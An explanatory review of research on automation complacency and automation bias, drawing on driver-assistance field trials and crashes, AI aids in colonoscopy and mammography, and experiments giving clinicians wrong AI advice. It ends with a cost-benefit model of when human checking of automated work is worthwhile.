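Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, filmed ten volunteers who used a Volvo S90 as their own car. The study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. The Volvo had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance, and Pilot Assist, which also keeps the car centred in its lane. The longer people used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or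 handle a phone. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020) quotes Reagan as saying that signs of disengagement more than doubled over the month. Once drivers were used to the lane centring, they were also more than 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when driving manually, though people rarely let go of the wheel when they are steering, so the baseline is low.

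Drivers using cruise control alone were no more disengaged than when driving manually. They still had to steer, and a driver who is steering notices within seconds if they have stopped looking at the road. Lane centring removes that feedback. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, field tests suggested that adaptive cruise control may have safety benefits, but neither those tests nor insurance claims showed similar benefits from adding lane centring.

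The pattern was less consistent in a larger analysis. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) divided 29 drivers of the same Volvo model into three groups because two software updates had changed Pilot Assist during the trial. In the first two groups, drivers were more likely to be distracted or hands-free with Pilot Assist in the second two weeks than in the first two. The third group was highly distracted from the start. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), drivers in that group were distracted more than 30% of the time that Pilot Assist was on.

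The third group might have become complacent within days, but it differed from the others in several ways. Its members drove a lot on motorways, and their training had stressed the benefits of the automation, whereas the other groups heard more about its limits. They also seem to have been keener phone users, since they held a phone for 9% of all the coded motorway driving, against 1.9% and 0.8% in the other groups. With nine or ten people in a group, one or two habitual phone users could account for much of the difference.

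The drivers also chose when to turn Pilot Assist on. Someone who already wants to answer a message may switch it on so that they can. That could explain why people are more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. It explains the increase from one fortnight to the next less well, unless people also learned over time to save their messages for the automation, which would be a kind of learned carelessness too.

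In another month-long study that IIHS describes, 14 people who were new to partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 about 12,000 miles on Autopilot. The car monitored their attention by sensing whether they applied a slight turning force to the wheel. If it detected none, it showed a reminder, then sounded alarms, then slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalation fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could wait before nudging the wheel. As the weeks went on, they also spent more of the time around the reminders looking away from the road or doing something else.

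These drivers did respond to feedback, but from the reminder system rather than the road. They learned to prevent alarms with an occasional nudge, which required no attention to traffic. The 64% drop may depend heavily on a few people, because only 72 warnings escalated all month and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a human operator whose job was to watch the road and intervene. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not correctly predict her path. It gave the operator no useful warning. The operator had been looking down at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

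The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road due to distraction by the phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and inadequate measures against automation complacency among the contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier, and it rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras pointed at its operators.

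The operator's behavior can be both complacency and a breach of the rules about phones under Parasuraman and Manzey's definition, since the operator monitored the car less than the job required and somebody died as a result. It is harder to establish that the operator had learned to look away. Many uneventful trips could plausibly have made it seem safe, but a crash investigation can't show what the operator would have done in a car that failed more often. The failure of Uber's managers to review the recordings fits the same pattern. Reviews could have revealed lapses that caused no accident, and without them the operators would have appeared reliable.

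### Two BlueCruise crashes and the official response

Investigators of a more recent crash had better evidence of where the driver was looking. On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at about 75 mph near San Antonio, Texas, under BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, when it hit a stationary Honda and killed the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the Honda had been in the Ford driver's line of sight for about 12 seconds.

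A camera in the Ford tracked his eyes. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road for one second, in three glances of 0.4 seconds or less, and at the central screen for the rest, where he was following directions to a charging station. Over the last 30 seconds, he looked away from the road for 14 to 20 seconds. The car warned him about this twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. After the second warning, the system counted each brief glance at the road as attention and restarted its timer, so it gave no further alert.

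The NTSB attributed his disengagement to "overreliance on and complacency with" the automation. Someone steering by hand could hardly look away for half of a 30-second stretch at 75 mph without drifting out of the lane. Still, navigation screens distract drivers in ordinary cars too, and there was no record of how he drove without BlueCruise. He had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles, and the NTSB ruled out his experience with it as a factor in the crash. That makes sense if the worry is that he didn't understand the system, but on the feedback model, long experience of a system that works is part of what makes a driver stop watching.

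The NTSB also found overreliance in a second BlueCruise crash, which killed two people in Philadelphia eight days later. That case is much weaker evidence because the driver had an estimated blood alcohol level about twice the legal limit, was doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone and was probably using a phone. The driver apparently held the phone at the top of the steering wheel, where the Ford's camera could not distinguish looking at the phone from looking at the road.

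Crashes involving partial automation are so rare that very few drivers will learn caution from one of their own. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that BlueCruise passed one billion miles in the autumn of 2026. By the end of 2025, Ford had told the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, of 35 crashes involving its partial automation, three of them fatal. The National Transportation Safety Board thinks such crashes are underreported. Even if there were ten times as many, there would be very roughly one crash for every three million miles, which is several lifetimes of driving for most people.

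In March 2026, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require cars with partial automation to warn drivers when short glances away add up over time, and to detect whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. In 2020 it had asked for standards to prevent automation complacency, but the United States still had none. Euro NCAP, Europe's car-safety rating programme, already expects a warning when a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds out of thirty, a limit the driver in San Antonio would have exceeded. A glance at the road must last two seconds to reset the count.

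NHTSA has been investigating Tesla's self-driving feature, which also needs constant supervision. Condon (2026) reports in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* that the agency raised an inquiry covering 3.2 million cars to the stage that can lead to a recall. The agency opened the inquiry because of crashes in which the feature failed to alert drivers in fog and other poor visibility. A driver who relied on those alerts would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Condon mainly warns against assuming that automation is involved whenever someone says it is. A driver in Katy, Texas, told police that the self-driving software was on when his Tesla hit a house and killed a woman inside, but the NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

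### Loss of attention and loss of skill

The drivers in San Antonio and Tempe presumably still knew how to brake. Bainbridge had also warned that skills fade without practice. Someone can recover from inattention as soon as they look up, but regaining a lost skill takes practice. To tell the two apart, researchers have to take the machine away and see how people manage.

Colonoscopy provides a test of whether doctors check less as a system becomes familiar. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals now use AI that draws a box on the screen around possible adenomas. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

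Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced this AI. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for other factors. The review's search found no other direct evidence of lost skill from medical AI.

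The doctors weren't randomly assigned to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The patients examined without AI afterwards may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons the adjustment didn't capture. The data also came from only six months in one country, a period short enough for seasonal differences to matter.

Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still using the AI in other examinations during those months, and may have got used to waiting for a box to appear, then kept doing so in examinations without it. An earlier eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues gives this some support, since doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the AI was on.

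In a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a related but less well-validated measure. The six experienced doctors had a rate of 28.3% before using the AI and 27.2% after its removal. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but there was practically no change after adjusting for differences between patients.

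Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and fade once the AI is gone. A temporary effect would fit a habit of attention better than a lost skill, but their trial cannot rule out a loss of skill. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a drop of about five percentage points. Those doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors did find more with it, but they were still learning and, by the last phase, had been in the study for well over a year on average, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss. A clearer test would follow doctors who do rely on the AI and measure their unaided detection while they are using it elsewhere and at intervals after it is gone.

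## Automation bias: trusting the machine's answer over other evidence

If the Polish doctors had got used to waiting for a box to appear, they were watching the screen less closely and also letting the software decide whether there was anything to find. In 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka called the second habit automation bias.

Automation bias is trusting a machine's advice over other evidence, while complacency is checking too rarely. A pilot who stops scanning the gauges on a quiet flight is complacent, though there is no advice to follow. Automation bias can occur even when people check, as when a pilot gets a fire warning, sees that the engine's temperature is normal and shuts the engine down anyway.

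Automation bias and complacency overlap in omission errors. A supervisor who misses a problem because an alarm stayed silent has looked too little and has also taken the silence to mean that all is well. Commission errors can also involve complacency, because someone who follows wrong advice may not have looked at anything else. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey's review, therefore treats both largely as problems of attention. To judge how far this is right, researchers need to know whether people who followed wrong advice had seen the evidence against it, but most experiments haven't recorded this.

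### Three proposed causes

One reason people might defer to a machine, according to the review, is that accepting an answer takes much less work than weighing evidence. Another is that people believe computers have more information or analyze it better than they do, which is sometimes true.

The remaining explanation is that people treat the machine as a colleague who shares responsibility for the task. People often try less hard in groups, which psychologists call social loafing. In a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, people working in threes thought of 75% as many uses for a common object as they did alone. They also made more than twice as many errors when watching for brief flashes on a screen.

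The remedy for automation bias depends on its cause. Making other evidence easier to consult should help people who skip it to save effort, but it would do little for those who think the computer knows better.

### Pilots and engine warnings

Some of the earliest evidence came from a flight simulator. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) had professional crews deal with an engine problem using either a paper or an electronic checklist. Of the crews advised by the electronic checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using paper.

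Even the paper group often got it wrong, so the problem was hard to diagnose even without automation. Crews who worked from memory also seemed to gather less information. Some of the harm may therefore have come from following a procedure by rote, which people can do without trusting a machine.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues later gave airline pilots a false message that an engine was on fire, with none of the other signs that a real fire would produce. All of the pilots who received it shut the engine down. A pilot might reasonably do this before being sure, rather than out of extreme deference to the message, because an engine fire is dangerous and an airliner can fly with one engine off. But some of them afterwards remembered other signs of fire that had not been there, which is harder to defend.

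### An unreliable aid beside accurate gauges

In a cockpit, it can be unclear which instrument to believe. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick removed this uncertainty in an experiment they published in 1999, which Skitka also reports in *Automation*. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when they passed markers on a map or when a gauge went into the red.

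Half of the participants had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and the map were always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six. They could have avoided all these errors by relying on the gauges and the map.

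Overall, though, the students with the aid did better, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for those without it. They gave about 11.2 more correct responses on the 88 routine events and about 6.2 fewer on the other twelve. The aid would therefore do more harm than good if a mistake on one of those twelve were more than about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on a routine event.

The students' questionnaire answers give some evidence about the proposed causes. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). The correlations were similar for agreement that the aid made them more accurate (0.44 and 0.59). But the students answered after the task, and someone who had followed the aid throughout might well give these reasons to explain having done so.

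Overconfidence in the machine doesn't explain the results very well. The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they thought its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. There was also little sign that the aid saved effort. Students with it found the task just as hard as students without it, reported trying just as hard and were no better at tracking the target. These measures are crude, though, and a student could skip a glance at a gauge without noticing that the work had become easier.

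### Cancers that the software missed

Radiologists use software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In 2004, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues studied what happens when the software leaves a cancer unmarked. People reading the mammograms without the software detected 46% of these cancers, while those using it detected 21%.

The unaided readers' low detection rate shows that these were difficult cases. The two conditions used different readers, and the test contained far more of the software's failures than would occur in a clinic. Still, the detection rate with the software was less than half the rate without it, which is a large difference to attribute to the choice of readers.

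In a 2009 review, Alberdi and colleagues argued that calling errors like the readers' "over-reliance" on software can mislead people about the causes, and so lead them to the wrong remedies. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all of the causes.

A reader can miss more of these cancers without looking any less carefully. Suppose a faint area has a 10% chance of being cancer, and the software marks 80% of such cancers but only 30% of the harmless areas. Out of 1,000 faint areas, the software leaves 20 of the 100 cancers and 630 of the 900 harmless areas unmarked. The chance that an unmarked area is cancer is therefore 20 in 650, or about 3%.

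A reader who takes the missing mark into account will dismiss more doubtful areas, including cancers that the software missed. That may be sound practice if the reader knows how often the software misses cancers of that kind. It leads to serious mistakes if the software is good at detecting obvious cancers but poor at detecting faint ones, and the reader knows only its average performance. Telling the reader to look harder would not help much, because they have already seen the area and judged it harmless.

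### Recording what people check

Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin used a simulation called AutoCAMS to separate people who hadn't checked the other evidence from people who had checked it and deferred to the machine anyway. The participant supervises a spacecraft's life-support system, which controls oxygen, pressure and other conditions by itself until a valve leaks or a sensor breaks. An automated aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and, in most versions, lists the steps for dealing with it. Meanwhile, the participant has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears at unpredictable times.

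The tank levels, flow rates and graphs that could confirm or refute a diagnosis are hidden until the participant clicks on them. Each click shows one of them for ten seconds, and the computer logs it. For each fault, the researchers worked out which values a person should look at to verify the diagnosis, then calculated what share of these the participant had opened before ordering a repair. Someone who opened three out of four scored 75%. This gave the researchers the kind of standard Moray had asked for, so the experiments also figure in the dispute over whether complacent people are behaving irrationally.

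Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), used the simulation to compare people who had experienced an aid's failures with people who had only been warned about them. They trained 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for not following instructions. They told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the aid also raised no alarm for two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenters gave feedback to make sure these students knew about both failures. For the others, the aid worked perfectly during training.

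In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly, then failed to raise an alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only received a warning, 80% overlooked this fault until conditions in the cabin were extremely critical, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The students who had only received a warning had also checked less while everything seemed normal, opening about 14 values a minute compared with 19 for the other group.

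When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, only 22% of the students who had only been warned overlooked it, close to the 18% among those who had experienced failures in training. This first-failure effect is much clearer than the one in Thackray and Touchstone's radar experiment. The improvement probably didn't happen just because the later fault was easier to spot, since the students who had experienced failures in training did no better on it than on the earlier one.

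At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it. Experiencing missed alarms in training made no difference. Both groups had been opening only about 60% of the values relevant to each diagnosis. During the first nine faults, students who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 89% of the relevant values, compared with 49% for those who followed it.

An earlier experiment by the same group found the reverse pattern. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch more closely for missed alarms. People seem to learn which part of a system is unreliable and continue to rely on the rest. If so, trainers have to show people each kind of failure they want them to look for.

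### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

In the first experiment of *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 42 students worked with an automated diagnostic aid and 14 worked without one. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. One in five of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every value needed to reject it.

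Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid (43%) followed its wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without one identified the same fault correctly. The number who followed the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly between versions of the aid that only named the fault and versions that also recommended or carried out the response.

Eleven of the 18 had opened every value they needed. Across all the earlier faults, students with an aid had opened 93.5% of the necessary values. They had gradually stopped opening values that were useful but not essential, which saved some effort. They were also slightly less thorough when verifying a diagnosis required operating the system as well as reading it, especially if their aid normally carried out repairs for them.

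Students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each value than they had when the aid was right. Students who followed it spent the same time as usual, which suggests they didn't notice the contradiction. If they had noticed it and decided to trust the aid, they would probably have slowed down too.

In the second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what they had seen. Eleven students had accepted it. Six of them had not opened all the values needed to check it. The other five had, but four couldn't report the values correctly. Three remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it was actually much lower. Only one student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid and followed the aid anyway.

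Four people is a small sample, and their memories may have changed to fit the decision they had just made. The same may have happened to the pilots who remembered signs of a fire that hadn't existed. But the timing in the first experiment doesn't depend on memory, and it also suggests that people looked without noticing the contradiction. Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed wrong advice had opened everything they needed to check it. An organisation that logs which documents its staff open could therefore record perfect checking by people who no longer take in what they read.

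### What one failure teaches

In the second experiment, half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of these 44 (4.5%) followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 (20.5%) who had not received one before. The early failure was visible, because the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair.

The early failure also reduced their trust, which took roughly 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking did not decline as trust returned. Over two hours, they opened 97% of the necessary values, compared with 92% for students who had not yet seen the aid fail. A habit of checking may last longer than the distrust that started it, although Lee and Moray's equation would predict that caution fades along with distrust. Two hours is too short to tell whether the habit would last through months of reliable service.

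The experiment gives little support to the idea that each success makes people more careless. Six of 22 students followed the wrong diagnosis when it came after five correct ones, and three of 22 followed it when it came after twenty. Learned carelessness would produce the opposite pattern, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

These experiments cannot establish a general rate of automation bias, because the share of people who followed the first wrong diagnosis ranged from about a fifth to about three-quarters, even with similar tasks and instructions.

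### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The AutoCAMS participants were students with a few hours of training. Several recent experiments have given wrong AI advice to doctors, who have years of experience with the decisions they make.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI system, but the experimenters had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

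Experience helped, but the very experienced readers still got more than half of these cases wrong. The figures exaggerate the harm because they compare wrong advice with right advice, rather than with no advice. Someone who would be correct 60% of the time alone might reach 80% with good advice and fall to 20% with bad advice. The bad advice would have lowered their accuracy by 40 points, but the comparison would show a gap of 60. The software was also wrong in 30% of the later cases, probably much more often than a hospital would accept.

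In a randomised study published in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues had 457 hospital clinicians diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI and about 11 percentage points lower with advice from a deliberately biased model. Visual explanations of the model's reasoning did not eliminate the effect, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice also pushed accuracy below the unaided level. Wrong advice can therefore be worse than none, although Jabbour's result suggests that comparing it with correct advice would overstate the loss.

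A language model can produce a written argument for a diagnosis, which doctors can consult or ignore. A 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan with 20 hours of training in using AI. They diagnosed six written cases using ordinary medical resources and optional recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

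Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for doctors whose recommendations had no planted errors, and the adjusted difference was 14 points. If the errors did not lower scores in the other three cases, they lowered scores in the affected cases by about twice as much. Neither the training nor the freedom to ignore the advice fully protected the doctors. The trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

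Doctors also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the same cases, the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. The paper presents this as a problem for collaboration between doctors and AI, and the result is also evidence that doctors don't simply adopt whatever a model recommends.

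In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues measured both tendencies in the same 46 dermatology doctors. Each doctor answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing an answer from an AI system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The doctors judged whether each citation supported the AI's answer, and could change their own answer.

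The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 64% of the time. In the 48 cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 65% of the time. Committing to an answer first may have made them less likely to defer to the AI than doctors who see its answer before forming their own.

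The doctors kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that no citation supported the AI's wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supporting citations at random, so the direction of influence is uncertain. A doctor already persuaded by the AI's answer may have read its sources more generously, even though the instructions were to judge the two separately.

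If the citations did change their minds, these doctors were weighing evidence, as people should with a machine's advice, but the AI had chosen that evidence. A doctor who reads only the passages a system cites can check whether they support its answer, but may never see a better source that contradicts it.

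## When checking less is reasonable and when it is an error

Checking takes time and attention from other work, so a supervisor who checks less than they could may be making a sensible trade-off. For example, a doctor who traced every citation back to its guideline, and then searched for better sources, would see very few patients.

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the research on complacency. They argued that someone with several things to watch should look most often at those most likely to need attention, and a machine that rarely fails is not one of them. Suppose the rest of the job leaves time for one look a minute at an automated gauge, and a fault there stays visible for ten seconds. A person who never skipped a look would still catch only about one fault in six, and looking more often would mean doing the job as a whole less well.

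In a 2003 paper, Moray reserved the word "complacent" for people who look less often than the best strategy requires. He called those who look more often "sceptical" and those who look as often as it requires "eutactic". People in any of these groups can miss a failure. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation, quotes Moray and Inagaki's objection that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when poor design may be at fault.

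### How often should a person look?

On this view, a researcher has to work out the best strategy before calling anyone complacent. One candidate comes from sampling theory, which the psychologist John Senders had applied to people watching dials. To follow a signal completely, an observer must sample it at least twice in each cycle of its fastest movement. If a pointer can swing up and back three times a minute, the observer must look at it at least every ten seconds, and can look less often at a slower pointer.

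The theory gives the number of looks needed to know everything a dial does, but not how important that information is. Under the theory, a reactor gauge and a coffee machine gauge need equal attention if their pointers move equally fast. The theory also doesn't fit sudden faults well. A machine that works for a month and then breaks has no regular movement to track, and the important factor is how long the supervisor has to fix the fault once it occurs.

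In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson, who had repeated the flight-simulator experiment, assign a cost to each person's way of dividing attention among the tasks. The best strategy in their model was the same regardless of how reliable the automation was, which seems to contradict Moray.

It could still be true of machines as unreliable as these. The computer that caught 87.5% of faults left the person two to find every ten minutes, and the one that caught 56% left seven. A person who looked every ten seconds would find a fault in one look in 30 with the better computer and about one in nine with the worse one. If missing a fault is worse than having to look 30 times, looking every ten seconds is worthwhile with either computer.

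By the model's standard, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored badly because they divided their attention inefficiently. But they became more efficient as the sessions went on, which suggests that inexperience with the task caused at least part of the problem.

The AutoCAMS experiments are a more direct reply to Moray because the researchers had set a standard for checking. The students in Bahner and colleagues' study did only about 60% of the checking it required, but someone defending them could say that they had other tasks and that the aid's diagnoses had all been right.

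This defence is only partly convincing. The experimenters had told the students to cross-check, and opening a value took one click. A partial check may also not be worth the time, since it can miss a wrong diagnosis. Nor does efficient sampling excuse the students in the later AutoCAMS experiments who opened everything they needed and still followed the wrong diagnosis.

### The "folk model" dispute

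Moray and Inagaki wanted a better test for complacency, but Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, doubted that the concept explained anything. They called it a folk model, a commonsense account of the mind that sounds scientific without meeting the standards of science. They argued that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking a broad notion down into things researchers can measure, that no observation could refute it, and that people stretch it to cover situations it was never meant for.

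Dekker and Hollnagel also criticised the concept of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on. They argued that explanations based on it are often circular, like those based on complacency, according to the summary by Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015) in *Situation awareness*.

Accident records give the critics some support. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and near misses involving track workers since 2005 and found that "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, present in 75% of them. Aerossurance, which reports the figure, raises the possibility that investigators were using a convenient label. In one near miss, close to Doncaster in May 2015, a team had walked back from its work site while trains were running. Nothing happened, so the team did the same after lunch. The team members all agreed that complacency had played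 a part, but the word adds little to the explanation that one uneventful walk had persuaded them the next would be safe.

In 2008 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered the critics by defending three concepts: situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure each through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, that each differs from performance, and that claims about them can turn out false. Complacency was not among the three, although it had been Dekker and Hollnagel's main example.

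Part of the research on complacency can be defended in a similar way. Experiments could refute the claim that people miss more failures of a machine whose reliability stays constant, and such experiments do not always find complacency. Thackray and Touchstone's radar experiment, for example, found none. Parasuraman and Manzey's later definition also partly meets Dekker and Hollnagel's call for more attention to what people do and less to states of mind that researchers can only infer. Their criticism is still right about accident reports that rely on circular reasoning.

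Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, suggested in 2012 that investigators stop using the label "complacency" and ask whether the person failed to see a risk or saw it and accepted it. To answer that, an investigator needs some idea of how large the risk was and what avoiding it would have required.

### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule combines these quantities. A check is worth making when

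p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that a given piece of work contains a fault, d is the chance that checking would find the fault, L is the loss that finding it would avoid, and c is the cost of the check, including whatever other work the supervisor puts off.

Suppose that L is $10,000, d is 0.5 and c is $10. A check is then worth 0.5 × 10,000 × p, or 5,000p dollars, on average. This equals the $10 cost when p is 0.002, or one fault in 500 tasks. If one task in 100 is faulty, a check is worth $50, so the supervisor should make it. If one in 1,000 is faulty, a check is worth $5, so the supervisor should do something else. Moray's busy operator has a large c, so checking is worthwhile only at a higher fault rate.

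The officers of the Royal Majesty can't use this defence. Comparing the GPS with the Loran-C receiver would have taken a few minutes, perhaps $10 of an officer's time, and the grounding cost about $7 million. If the comparison was certain to expose the error in time, it was worth making as long as the chance of such an error was above one in 700,000. The GPS had worked well for three and a half years, or about 31,000 hours. Even if the officers had verified its position every hour, that record would have been too short to show that the chance was below one in 700,000, so it could not have justified skipping the comparison.

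A check that only repeats the system's own report has a d close to zero and is a waste of time at any fault rate. L is zero if the supervisor learns of the fault too late to act on it. If a check sometimes leads people to "correct" work that was right, c should include the average harm from those mistakes.

Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on whose losses the supervisor counts. If the supervisor bears only a tenth of the loss, L is $1,000 for them, and checking pays only when more than one task in 50 is faulty. At a fault rate of one in 100, it is in their interest to stop checking, even though their employer loses $50 on average for every $10 check they skip. Telling them to be less complacent won't change that incentive.

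### How long a good record has to be

Supervisors rarely know p, so they have to estimate it from the system's record. One way is to begin by treating every fault rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. A system with fault rate p completes n tasks in a row without a fault with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so each success counts against the higher rates. Weighting every possible rate by that probability gives an expected fault rate of

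∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Before any evidence the estimate is a half. After one success it is a third, which is how little the track workers near Doncaster had learned from one uneventful walk, though they presumably knew other things about the risk. After 498 verified successes the estimate is 1/500, the threshold in the example, and from then on the supervisor can reasonably stop checking.

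A uniform prior is pessimistic, but with a threshold this low, a more optimistic prior makes only a modest difference. Someone who starts out expecting one fault in 100, with a confidence worth 98 successes, still needs 400 more. Under the uniform prior, a supervisor who finds one faulty task in the record needs 997 verified successes to reach the threshold, about twice as many as with no faults. In the second of Manzey and colleagues' 2012 experiments, trust recovered after roughly 20 correct diagnoses. One failure and 20 successes give an expected fault rate of 2/23, or about 9%.

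The word "verified" matters because a check in the example finds only half of all faults, so a task that passes may still contain one. Supporting the same estimate would take about twice as many clean checks, nearly 1,000.

Now suppose that the supervisor doesn't check at all and notices only the faults that cause visible trouble, which are one in ten. The chance of seeing no trouble in n tasks is then (1 − p/10)ⁿ, and the expected fault rate is about 10/(n + 2). It takes almost 5,000 apparent successes to bring this down to 1/500. Someone who counts 498 tasks without visible trouble as verified will estimate one fault in 500, when the evidence supports an estimate of one in 50. They will then stop checking far too early, even if the rest of their reasoning is correct.

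The rule also leaves out a benefit of checking beyond the loss avoided today. Each check provides evidence about p, which improves every later decision. Someone who will use a system for years therefore has a reason to check it more at the start than the rule calls for, and to keep checking some tasks after the threshold.

### Can a better machine make the whole less safe?

Making a machine more reliable could in principle let more faults through if people then check it less. The rate of undetected faults is the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures the supervisor misses.

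| Failures per 1,000 tasks | Share missed | Undetected failures per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 2 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.5 |

If a machine fails once in 100 tasks and its supervisor misses 20% of the failures, two failures get through per 1,000 tasks. If a new machine fails once in 1,000 tasks and the supervisor becomes so careless that they miss 80% of the failures, only 0.8 get through per 1,000 tasks. The new machine is safer, with less than half as many uncaught failures, even though the supervisor misses four times as large a share of them.

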